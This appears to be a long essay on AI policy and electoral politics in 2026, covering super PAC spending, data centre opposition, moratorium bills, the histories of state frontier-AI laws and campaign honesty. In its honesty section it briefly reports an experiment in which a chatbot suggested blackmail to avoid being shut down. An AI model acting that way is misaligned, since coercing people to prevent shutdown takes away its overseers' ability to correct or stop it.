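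The Transformer article predicted in February that other Democrats would become more afraid of AI regulation if Bores lost. The opposite seems to have happened. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026), published just before the midterms, counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements on holding technology companies to account. It found two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and wants Democrats to keep attacking them, so it has an interest in a high count. Its definition is also broad, covering power bills and corruption as well as the dangers of AI, but the increase is too large for the definition alone to explain.

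### Money and results in November

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the cycle, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker that White runs. They spent most of it before the general election campaign. As of 26 October, Leading the Future had put only $7.4 million into general election races, although its network had $34 million in cash. The table compares the two networks in some of the closest races and includes money they spent on a candidate in the primary. It is based on tallies by Sataua and by White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

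| Race | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | None listed | Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | None listed | Sam Forstag (Democrat) |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | None listed | Don Davis (Democrat) |
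| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz |
| Alabama, 2nd District | None listed | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) | Shomari Figures (Democrat) |
| Colorado, 8th District | None listed | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts |

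Party explains these results better than AI does. Democrats won every race in the table that they contested, no matter which network had helped their opponent. The Republicans whom Public First supported lost in Florida and Alabama, even though the network wants stronger AI rules, and the only winner in the table whom Leading the Future supported was a Democrat.

The same happened to Republican groups with no connection to AI. The Senate Leadership Fund, the party's main super PAC for Senate races, spent $345 million in races with a declared winner, and only 3% of it supported the winning side, according to PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026). Any network that backed Republicans in competitive seats was likely to do badly that night.

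Headlines about the AI industry's defeat also combined AI and cryptocurrency spending. White found that the two industries' groups together spent nearly $75 million backing the losing side in competitive races. About $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money spent on the Ohio Senate race.

South Carolina's Senate race is the strongest evidence that hostility to AI can change an election result. Graham had more support from the AI industry than any other candidate in a competitive general election, and Andrews attacked her for it with the nickname "Data Center Darline". Andrews won by 4.4 percentage points in a state that Democrats had long considered unwinnable. But Democrats also won Senate seats that night in Kansas and Texas, where the AI industry spent little or nothing, so Andrews might have won without the nickname.

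Hostility had a clearer effect on the super PACs. Sledge calculated that, by late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and campaign finance experts told him the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future raised no new money in the third quarter. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

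This weakens a threat that Anton Leicht took very seriously when he advised safety advocates to make a deal. A congressional office has less reason to fear a super PAC if candidates can be attacked for accepting its help. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and it can spend that in primaries, where few people vote and advertisements don't have to mention AI. Particle.news' *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads* reports that both networks preferred to run ads about immigration, Trump and health care.

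### Forty ballot measures and one percent

On the same day, voters decided 41 local contests related to data centres, and the side opposing development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for data centres and other developments.

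Yet almost nobody said that AI had decided how they voted for candidates. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, reported that only 1% of people in the firm's post-election survey named AI as what drove their vote, putting it last. In an October *New York Times*/Siena poll that let people answer in their own words, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as their most important issue (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*).

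These results are compatible because voters were answering different questions. On a ballot measure, someone who dislikes the data centre can vote against it without giving up anything else. In an election for Congress, the same person must choose between two candidates who also differ on prices, abortion and Trump. A Republican in rural Kansas could reject the data centre and still vote for a Republican senator who supports the industry. At the Newsweek event that Mills covered, Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said Democratic and Republican areas had voted in much the same way on data centres.

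The places were also unusual, because towns tend to vote on data centres where somebody wants to build one and residents have already organised against it. The 40 victories therefore show how people vote when the issue affects their own town, while most people in a national poll have no such project nearby.

Voters who choose purely on AI could decide a very close race even if they make up only 1% of the electorate. In a House race with 300,000 voters, they would number 3,000. If all of them switched from the Republican to the Democrat, the gap between the candidates would change by 6,000 votes, or two percentage points. The actual change would be smaller, because many of them would have voted for the Democrat anyway. Even in North Carolina's 1st District, the closest race in the table, the gap was about 3.3 points.

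A poll that allows only one answer may also miss some of AI's influence. A voter who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill will probably cite the cost of living as the reason for their vote. Tech Oversight found that candidates most often connected technology companies with living costs or corruption, so a poll would count much of the campaign against AI under those issues.

*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), by four survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts, suggests that the Republican Party's connections with an unpopular industry may have contributed to its defeat. In the researchers' August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed a data centre in their community, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans. The suggestion is plausible, but the survey only measured opinions of data centres, so the title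 claims more than the survey can support. To find out whether those opinions changed votes, researchers would need to follow the same people from August to November, or compare similar districts where the subject did and didn't come up.

A legislator can learn different lessons from the two results. The ballot measures suggest that approving an unpopular data centre is politically risky, since voters can easily see who did it. Two governors seem to have recognised this risk before election day. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, noted that Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had both become more sceptical of data centres during the campaign. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so becoming more sceptical did not guarantee a win.

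The 1% figure is more reassuring for a legislator who wants to help the industry in some obscure way. Hardly any voters will base their vote on an audit requirement, so a legislator who quietly weakens one runs little risk. A legislator who supports the requirement also has little to fear from voters. Buchanan's poll also found that people named AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies, as industries that Democrats should crack down on. Voters seem willing to let politicians regulate AI but not inclined to punish those who don't.

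Politicians may act on beliefs about public opinion that go further than the polls justify. Two days after the election, Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, wrote in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026) that his party had lost ground on AI safety and needed legislation to win the issue back by 2028. If enough Republicans agree, hostility to AI will affect votes in Congress even if it swayed few voters in November.

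### The "techlash trap"

Some Democrats worry instead that attacking technology companies loses their party votes. *Democrats' Techlash Trap*, a report by Dave Vorland for the Chamber of Progress, makes this argument, and Saunders sets it out in detail in *AIPolitics 18*. Vorland says Biden's officials expected to win back working-class voters by suing big technology companies, but lost many of them, along with young men who use and like technology. He calls this approach "faculty lounge populism", a phrase he borrowed from another Democratic strategist.

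Vorland relies heavily on polls. In one by David Shor, a Democratic pollster, the seven largest technology companies averaged a net favourability of +34 in November 2025, while "Big Tech" as a category scored −2. People may dislike the industry in general but like individual companies whose services they use. In 2024, Trump beat Kamala Harris by 56% to 42% among voters without a college degree.

Another poll, by the Democratic firm Slingshot Strategies in August 2024, asked what the Federal Trade Commission should concentrate on. The answers were much more favourable to some kinds of regulation than to others:

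| Action by the Federal Trade Commission | Support |
|---|---|
| Data security | 87% |
| Notifying people when companies lose their data | 84% |
| Banning hidden fees | 79% |
| Making subscriptions easy to cancel | 77% |
| Suing Meta over Instagram and WhatsApp | 29% |
| Suing Microsoft over its purchase of a games company | 19% |

The Chamber of Progress has an obvious interest in the conclusion. It is a centre-left coalition whose corporate partners include technology companies, and it published the report through a new project that aims to "restore tech optimism in the Democratic Party". Saunders points out these links and the partisan origins of some of the polling, but thinks the report identifies a real problem for Democrats.

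Its evidence doesn't establish that attacks on technology companies caused the losses. Voters without degrees had been leaving the Democrats for years, and in 2024 they were also concerned about inflation and immigration. Few of them would have heard of a lawsuit over a games company, so it is unlikely to have made them change parties. Opinion of AI is also much worse than that of the technology companies. In McGuire's figures for American voters, AI has a net favourability of −20.

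The midterms count against the strongest form of Vorland's argument. Democrats ran against technology companies in well over a hundred races and had one of their best results in decades. But a result that good could easily hide a small loss of votes, and some candidates might have won by more with a different message. Tech Oversight replies that campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them, so more than 130 campaigns are unlikely to have chosen a harmful one. This is a fair point, but a message can test well against a weak alternative without being the best one available.

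Even if Vorland is right, the report is a bigger problem for AI populism than for technical rules. The Slingshot poll suggests that voters care more about practical protections than about punishing large companies. The second most popular action on its list was a duty to notify people about lost data, which is similar to a duty to report serious AI incidents. Saunders places Bores and Gavin Newsom, who signed SB 53, among the Democrats friendly to AI, even though both helped to enact rules for frontier developers. A candidate could follow most of Vorland's advice and still campaign for mandatory incident reporting.

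### Why blocking a measure is easier than passing a law

Opponents of a measure need to win at only one stage to block it. The freeze on state AI laws needed approval from the House, the Senate and the president, and it failed because a few Republican senators wouldn't support it. A data centre needs land, power and permits, and local voters can sometimes stop it by refusing one of them. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that, after the midterms, Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45% of planned American data centre expansion.

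Electing candidates is harder because voters have many other reasons to choose between them, and a sympathetic winner still has to persuade colleagues. Passing a technical law is harder still because supporters must win at every stage, and opponents can weaken the bill at any of them without defeating it.

New York's RAISE Act shows how this can happen after the public stage of lawmaking is over. Both chambers of the legislature had passed the bill when Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes. According to Transformer, the version she signed was much weaker, apparently at the request of Silicon Valley investors and executives. Voters who wanted AI regulated could see that New York had enacted an AI safety law, but very few would have known that it lacked the independent tests. The public can care about AI and still pay as little attention to the wording of a bill as it did to the takeover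 rules that Culpepper studied.

The midterms made a federal law more likely, mainly by changing who controls Congress. On the morning after the vote, Hashim thought Democrats might hold as many as 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. Even then, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. They would need 11 Republican senators and 29 House Republicans to override a veto from Trump.

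Democrats also disagree about which law to pass. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes many proposals in the weeks before the election, each presented as the right way forward. Some Republicans had also moved toward regulation. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee responsible for much of technology policy, said he supported a "kill switch" for models that go rogue.

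Voters alone do not explain these proposals. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, published after the election, adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. The idea came from specialists, who had just seen new evidence that AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Voters had not asked for it, and the subject barely featured in the campaign. The White House had already started work on incident reporting in October, when its new Super Intelligence Force told one of its members, Emil Michael, to set up a reporting system. Both steps were possible without voters knowing what a frontier model is.

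Public hostility may still help such a bill by making it embarrassing to oppose. Its supporters will have to persuade some legislators who won safe seats with help from Leading the Future and can vote against an audit requirement with little fear of losing those seats.

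## Whether popular pressure produces rules that reduce the risk

Few voters choose a candidate because of AI, but local opposition has already stopped a lot of the industry's building work. American developers cancelled at least $260 billion of data centre investment in the first nine months of 2026 after sustained opposition, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). No other popular demand about AI has had as large an effect.

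It is much harder to say whether the cancellations reduced the danger from advanced AI. A measure could do that by slowing work on the most capable models, which would give researchers more time to learn how to control them. It could also help officials find out what developers are building, or give officials the power to stop it. People usually oppose data centres for other reasons, such as their water supply or electricity bills, so any effect on AI risk is a by-product.

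### What opponents of data centres have stopped

Several organisations track the opposition, and their totals differ because they count different things. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, includes projects that opponents only delayed, while Heatmap News counts only cancellations. Data Center Watch published its figures for early 2026 in *Q1 2026* (2026). The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) report its other totals. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives a lower estimate for the third quarter.

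| Count | Period | What it includes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, reported by The Online Citizen | All of 2025 | Projects blocked or delayed | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | 75 projects blocked or delayed | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, reported by TechSpot | April to June 2026 | 45 projects blocked or delayed | $68 billion |
| Heatmap News | July to September 2026 | Projects cancelled | About $130 billion |
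| McLaren | July to September 2026 | Planned investment halted | $64 billion |

These figures can't reliably be added together because the same project may appear in more than one count. The third-quarter estimates differ by a factor of two, and Heatmap News thinks its own is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. But the trackers agree that opposition has grown since 2025. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Relae, a climate company, counted 16 projects stopped by community opposition in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier.

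The $260 billion in cancellations equals about a third of a year's investment by the country's largest technology companies, which Heatmap News puts at more than $800 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to make $720–740 billion of capital investments in 2026.

Comparing the full value of cancelled data centres with a single year's spending makes the opposition look more powerful than it is, because a large data centre takes years to build and fill. If the cancelled projects would have taken four years, the loss is $65 billion a year, or about 8% of this year's investment. The companies also spend abroad, and much of the money buys equipment that they can install elsewhere. At Google, servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter.

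Some of the projects might have stalled anyway. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that up to half of the world's data centres due that year could be late, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment.

Figures for electrical capacity suggest an even smaller effect from formal bans. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that the bans are holding up 2.3 gigawatts, equivalent to about 6% of the 38 gigawatts expected to open in 2027. After the midterms, Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans might affect about 45% of planned expansion, but that figure describes a possible effect.

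Some places banned data centers before anybody asked to build one, which makes the small number of delayed projects less surprising. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that Harpersville, Alabama, passed a six-month moratorium without having received a proposal, and that Independence County, Arkansas, passed one that lasts through 2031. Most of the money in Heatmap's total was instead lost when residents fought a particular project and the developer gave up.

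Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reports that construction continues despite the cancellations and moratoria. Most projects due in 2027 are already under way, while those planned for 2028 and later are more exposed to new restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026). Local opposition has therefore probably done little to delay the next generation of models, though it could delay later ones more.

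### Would fewer data centres make AI safer?

A company short of computing power can choose what to give up, because it uses similar machines to train new models, run experiments and answer customers' questions. If it thinks it is in a race to build superintelligence, it may raise prices or limit free accounts before it cuts back on training. A shortage might do more harm to a small company that rents its computers than to a frontier developer with its own sites. Engineers can also make an existing model more capable without a new data centre, by giving it better tools and instructions.

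Developers can also build elsewhere. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota, where the moratorium doesn't apply. New York has paused very large data centres statewide, but Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, reported in August that governors and legislators in other states were hesitant to follow.

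If enough states did follow, companies might build more data centers abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* leaves open whether limits on American construction will push a meaningful share of computing overseas. A Californian company that trained a model in another country would still have duties under SB 53, because the act covers developers based on how much computation they use. But American officials couldn't easily inspect the data center or order it shut down, and a foreign government might find it easier to steal the model. The United States could end up with less control over AI that was advancing almost as fast.

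Supporters of a moratorium can reply that moving is slow, since a new site needs land, power and many scarce chips. If superintelligence is only a few years away, even one year's delay would be valuable. This is a reasonable argument for a national moratorium, which companies could not avoid by moving to another county, but a much weaker one for the current mix of local moratoriums.

Officials also learn almost nothing about the models from local moratoria. Governments use the pause to write rules on land, water, electricity and noise. A county could learn how loud a data center will be without learning whether the AI it runs can help make a biological weapon. Brookings scholars Turner Lee and West argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) for holding the companies accountable. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) similarly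 objects from the left that moratoria won't give the public democratic control of AI.

Residents often object to the nondisclosure agreements that hide the terms of a data center project, and this complaint could be more useful to safety specialists. Some states now restrict these agreements. A law that also made developers name a data center's largest users would help officials work out who has enough computing power to train a frontier model.

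### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium

In March 2026 Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centres. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would ban building or upgrading any site used to develop or run AI models at scale. It would also cover other sites above 20 megawatts if they had the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI data centres.

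The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. One condition directly addresses dangerous AI by requiring the federal government to approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are "safe and effective" and do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". This is much stronger than anything in SB 53.

The other conditions are about different problems. Congress would have to adopt policies that prevent job losses from AI and share the companies' wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise anyone's electricity bill, worsen climate change or receive a subsidy. They would have to create union jobs, and nearby communities could refuse them.

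The bill would give companies a strong reason to accept testing, since they couldn't expand without it. But it would make testing depend on everything else in the list, so if Congress agreed on independent tests but deadlocked over how to share the companies' wealth, the moratorium would stay in place. The approval requirement also wouldn't cover models that a company used only internally.

The bill's reporting rules come close to being useful for safety. The secretary of energy would publish a report every three months on each AI data centre, and could use subpoenas and inspections to get the information. The reports would cover subjects such as water, noise, cooling chemicals and wages, but not which models a company trains there or how much computation it uses. Adding those two items would give the government some of the information that safety specialists want most.

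To stop companies from moving abroad, the bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws, which at present would include American allies as well as China. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, by Shakeel Hashim, calls this "at best a stopgap solution" and points out that the bill doesn't discuss how to reach an international treaty. Hashim also objects that the bill never defines "safe" or "effective".

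He worries more about who controls the coalition. He describes AI safety as "a very junior partner" in it. He notes that Sanders spoke at length about extinction when announcing the bill, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs.

The House version, which Ocasio-Cortez introduced in June, gives Hashim some support. In its summary of the safety condition, her office's press release, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), mentions health, privacy, civil rights and "long-term economic and social stability", but not the future of humanity. The bill's text may differ, but the press release shows what a politician thinks supporters will care about.

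Hashim doesn't advise safety advocates to abandon the populists. He thinks strong rules written by experts may be even less likely to pass, so a popular movement could be the only way to get extinction risk considered. The bill that Sanders announced with Greg Casar in September has since given him some reason for hope, because it deals with superintelligence directly and doesn't make the public wait for cheaper electricity first.

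Another critic from the safety side, in *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, fears that opponents will dismiss later limits on computing power as environmentalism in disguise, but accepts that the bill might make a pause easier to discuss. That may be the bill's main effect, because it has no realistic chance of becoming law. By September it had no Senate co-sponsors, and the House version had 14 Democratic supporters, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers*.

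### Chatbots, jobs and public ownership

Limits on chatbots for children don't slow frontier development. California's SB 243 requires companies to follow a procedure when a user talks about suicide, remind children that they are talking to a machine, and report each year on how often they refer users to crisis services. Character.AI, a large companion chatbot company, went further after several lawsuits and barred under-18s from open-ended chat. A frontier developer could do the same without changing how it trains its models.

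The lawsuits may do more for AI safety than the limits. Families who sue can demand a company's internal documents, which may reveal what it knew about a danger and when. In 2025 a federal judge let Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI go ahead and treated the chatbot as a product, so the company could be liable for a defective design. In March 2026 jurors in California held Meta and YouTube responsible for harm that a child had suffered from the addictive design of their products. If courts apply this reasoning to frontier models, a developer that releases one without proper testing could owe enormous damages. However, lawsuits come after the harm, and an extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

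Protecting jobs could slow frontier development indirectly. Investors fund ever larger models partly because they expect AI to do a lot of paid work, so a broad limit on replacing workers would reduce what those models could earn. But most existing protections are narrow. Hollywood writers won limits on AI in their 2023 contract, for example, but this had no noticeable effect on the race between AI companies.

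Unions also want employers to disclose when AI replaces people. This would help officials follow the economy, and it could also help them assess safety risks if it covered AI companies' own laboratories. Many specialists fear AI that improves itself, and one sign of it would be a developer's models doing most of its research. A rule that applied only to layoffs would miss this, because a company can automate research without dismissing anyone.

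The effect of public stakes in AI companies depends on what rights come with the shares. Trump and Sanders both proposed such stakes in June 2026. In 2025 the American government took almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but it got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. That year it also got a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. A golden share with a veto over releasing a model, or over letting AI design its successor, would give the government more power than any technical rule now in force.

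Public ownership of ordinary shares in AI companies might make AI more dangerous. A government that planned to pay every citizen a dividend from OpenAI's profits would lose money whenever it delayed a model. Voters who owned part of the companies might also become less hostile to them.

### How three technical bills fared

Technical rules have mostly come from a small group of legislators and specialists. The table tracks three state bills meant to regulate frontier developers directly.

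| Bill | Who pushed it | How far the public was involved | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | Scott Wiener, with the Center for AI Safety's campaign arm, Encode and an economic justice group | Favourable polls, a letter from actors and other celebrities, and a letter from AI company employees | The planned state agency first, then the whole bill |
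| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Wiener, Encode and other sponsors, using an expert group's advice | Very little | Audits, and most of the stronger duties in SB 1047 |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, a state senator | Polls and a letter from parents | A ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, independent tests and most of the penalties |

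SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, include a way to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. It covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Californian members of Congress opposed it. Wiener removed a proposed regulator and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue developers that had not yet caused harm. Both chambers then passed the bill by wide margins.

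Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky, and that it might give the public a false sense of security because smaller models could be just as dangerous. This was a serious objection to the threshold, but extending the bill to smaller models would have led more companies to oppose it.

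A politician can give some members of a broad alliance what they need most and then disappoint them on the shared goal, as Newsom did with actors. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, supported SB 1047, and more than a hundred Hollywood figures asked him to sign it. But actors also wanted protection from digital copies of themselves, and Newsom signed two laws on that subject twelve days before he vetoed the frontier AI bill.

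After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency, a system for reporting incidents and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener based SB 53 on those ideas. Anthropic endorsed the bill. The new act kept the computing threshold that Newsom had criticised, but required much less of the companies above it. SB 53 came about more because Newsom needed an acceptable second attempt than because of any public campaign. California also passed SB 243 that autumn, so in this case a popular law about children did not displace one about frontier models.

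New York came closer to testing whether concern about one harm can help a rule about another. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In December, more than 150 parents asked Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it without changes. Some had lost children after harm from chatbots or social media, and this technical rule would probably not have prevented those deaths.

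Hochul rewrote the bill anyway, modeling it largely on SB 53. She removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum penalty from $30 million to $3 million. But the final law added an office to oversee developers and kept the original bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's usual 15 days.

In 2026 Governor Hochul launched the country's first statewide moratorium on very large data centres. She was willing to confront the industry over land and electricity, although she had earlier given way on what developers may release. One explanation is that voters could notice a stopped data centre much more easily than a clause missing from the RAISE Act.

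### Britain's Online Safety Act

Supporters of starting from everyday concerns often cite Britain, where a family's loss helped produce a broad system of regulation. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died by suicide in November 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm and depression on social media. Her father, Ian Russell, began speaking publicly about it in January 2019. In 2022 a coroner found that the "negative effects of online content" had contributed to her death.

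The Online Safety Act followed in 2023 and requires online services to assess and reduce the risks they create. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information, carry out inspections and impose fines as large as those ControlAI later proposed in its draft ban on superintelligence. The act covers terrorism, fraud and intimate images as well as self-harm, so sympathy for the Russells helped pass rules about quite different dangers.

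But the government had started work before the public had heard of Molly Russell. It published proposals on internet safety in October 2017, a month before her death, and promised a new law in May 2018. Meanwhile, specialists working with the Carnegie UK Trust had developed the idea that platforms should owe users a duty of care, much as employers do to their staff. Ian Russell's campaign could build on this work. It made the subject urgent and gave politicians a reason to keep going through several changes of prime minister.

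The act also became broader without Parliament starting over each time. Ministers can add new priority offences, and Ofcom can update its codes of practice. After the scandal over sexualised images from Grok, the government moved to bring more AI chatbots under the act. This is good evidence for Trippenbach and colleagues' claim that a regulator set up for one danger can later take on others.

The Online Safety Act has considerable defects. Children can get round age checks with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal the act, the foundation behind Wikipedia challenged part of it in court, and the party Reform UK calls it censorship. Progress was also slow. In January 2025, Ian Russell warned the prime minister that Britain was going backwards on online safety. The main protections for children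 took effect that July, almost eight years after his daughter Molly died, and frontier AI developers release several generations of models in that time.

The act has also expanded only in how it regulates the services people use and what those services show them. It doesn't cover a model that a company keeps for its own researchers, and Ofcom can't stop a developer from training a model. Ministers could not turn the act into a system for controlling superintelligence by adding another offence to the list.

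### When pressure over one harm carried another rule

A 1962 American drug law is a better precedent in one respect, because the public was angry about one problem and Congress also solved another. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating the drug industry, mainly over high prices, but by that summer his bill was weak and in trouble. Americans then learned about thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept it off the American market.

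Within three months Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it. That requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. But it was already in Kefauver's bill, and legislators who wanted to respond quickly could pass it alongside stronger safety rules. Kefauver's main proposals to lower drug prices did not survive.

Both the drug law and the Online Safety Act benefited from work that specialists had done before the public became angry. Campaigners for AI rules can now draw on similar work, in the detailed texts of the FRONTIER Act and several state laws. But companies already had to send new drugs to a federal agency before the drug law passed, so Congress could add a question to an existing review. No American agency must approve a frontier model before release, so campaigners would have to use a chatbot scandal to help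 create a review as well as to decide what it covered.

It also helps if campaigners can refuse a weaker law. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a Californian property developer, collected enough signatures to put a strict privacy measure on the ballot, while the public was still angry that Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. He offered to withdraw the measure if legislators passed an acceptable law by the deadline, and they did within a week. The parents who wrote to Hochul understood the RAISE Act well enough to ask for it unchanged, but they had no comparable threat to make.

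These cases are all successes, so they don't show how often a scandal leads only to a narrow law or to nothing. They do suggest that campaigners should look for popular AI bills that specialists could build on later. A child safety law, for example, could set up a regulator with the power to inspect a company's models, order tests, and add new dangers to its remit. If the law covered models before release, specialists could build on it even if most voters had wanted only safer chatbots. An age limit or a measure to lower electricity bills would not give them that foundation.

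## What borrowed messages and allies cost in honesty, trust and party division

Suppose parents spend a year campaigning for a child safety law that lets a regulator inspect AI models before release. After winning, they learn that the specialists who drafted the inspection powers were mainly thinking about superintelligence. Some parents wouldn't mind, because the law protects their children as promised. Others would feel that the specialists had used them, and opponents of regulation would repeat their complaint.

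### Lying, emphasis and concealment

A campaigner lies to the parents if he tells them something he believes is false, such as that chatbots have killed thousands of children. But he can honestly spend most of his time on chatbots, even if he thinks extinction is the greater danger, as long as what he says about them is true and he thinks it matters. This becomes concealment if he also tries to keep the parents from learning his main reason, perhaps because he expects they would leave.

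People in this debate disagree mostly about concealment, and about emphasis so heavy that it misleads the audience about the size of a problem. Hardly anyone defends lying, and some selective emphasis is unavoidable because no leaflet can include everything.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a case of heavy emphasis. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Few people watched it until Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then reached 10 million views.

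The new title had a basis in the paper, so it wasn't a lie. But the researchers had deliberately left the model no acceptable way to reach its goal, and Anthropic had not seen such blackmail in real use. Someone who saw only the title could easily form a false belief about ordinary chatbots.

### The dispute over deepfakes

ControlAI, which now insists on telling politicians about extinction, began a campaign in December 2023 against deepfakes, AI-made images, voices or videos that a reasonable person would think were real. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* records that 64 British legislators supported a ban, and describes the organisations in the campaign's coalition as "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere".

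Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, criticised ControlAI's deepfake campaign in a discussion there of Alfour's *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026). He thought the campaign had exaggerated the harm with "extremely cherry-picked statistics". He also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith, because he doubted that its staff thought deepfakes were so terrible and suspected that they mostly wanted to slow AI down. He thought that without the extinction risk, regulating AI heavily to stop deepfakes would not be worth it.

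The first charge has some merit. ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) reports that deepfake fraud increased by 3,000% between 2022 and 2023. That is 31 times as much fraud, but the total could still be small if there was little in 2022, and readers can't tell from the growth rate alone.

Alfour replied that the campaign had made straightforward claims: criminals use deepfakes for fraud and nonconsensual sexual images, and anyone can make one from a single photo or ten seconds of someone's voice. He asked how serious Habryka thought ControlAI had made the problem sound, and invited him to write up his case against regulation. But Alfour didn't say how much the group worried about deepfakes for their own sake, so the charge of bad faith remains a guess.

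Habryka was in effect asking whether ControlAI would have wanted the deepfakes ban if there were no extinction risk. That is a very demanding test of honesty, because people often support a law for two reasons when neither would be enough alone. A legislator who signed to protect victims of fake pornography would care more about whether the ban would work and whether ControlAI would admit its other reason if asked. ControlAI's website listed the deepfakes campaign alongside campaigns on the most general AI models and on companies' safety policies, so a curious legislator could have found out about the group's wider interests.

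Alfour's own standard is stricter than this. He wants people in AI policy who fear extinction to make that "abundantly clear", and a website that legislators have to look up hardly does that. The borrowed message also had no obvious advantage in recruiting legislators. ControlAI signed up 64 in about a year with a message about deepfakes, and later 125 in 17 months with one about extinction.

### Testing messages on the public

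Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's deep learning research team and now teaches and invests in AI, accuses organisations of "surveying the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI" (Ng, 2026, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*). He points to a large British study, apparently Social Change Lab's trial, in which messages about extinction did badly. He expects campaigners to talk about war and the environment instead, and says that lost jobs and harm to children also move people to act.

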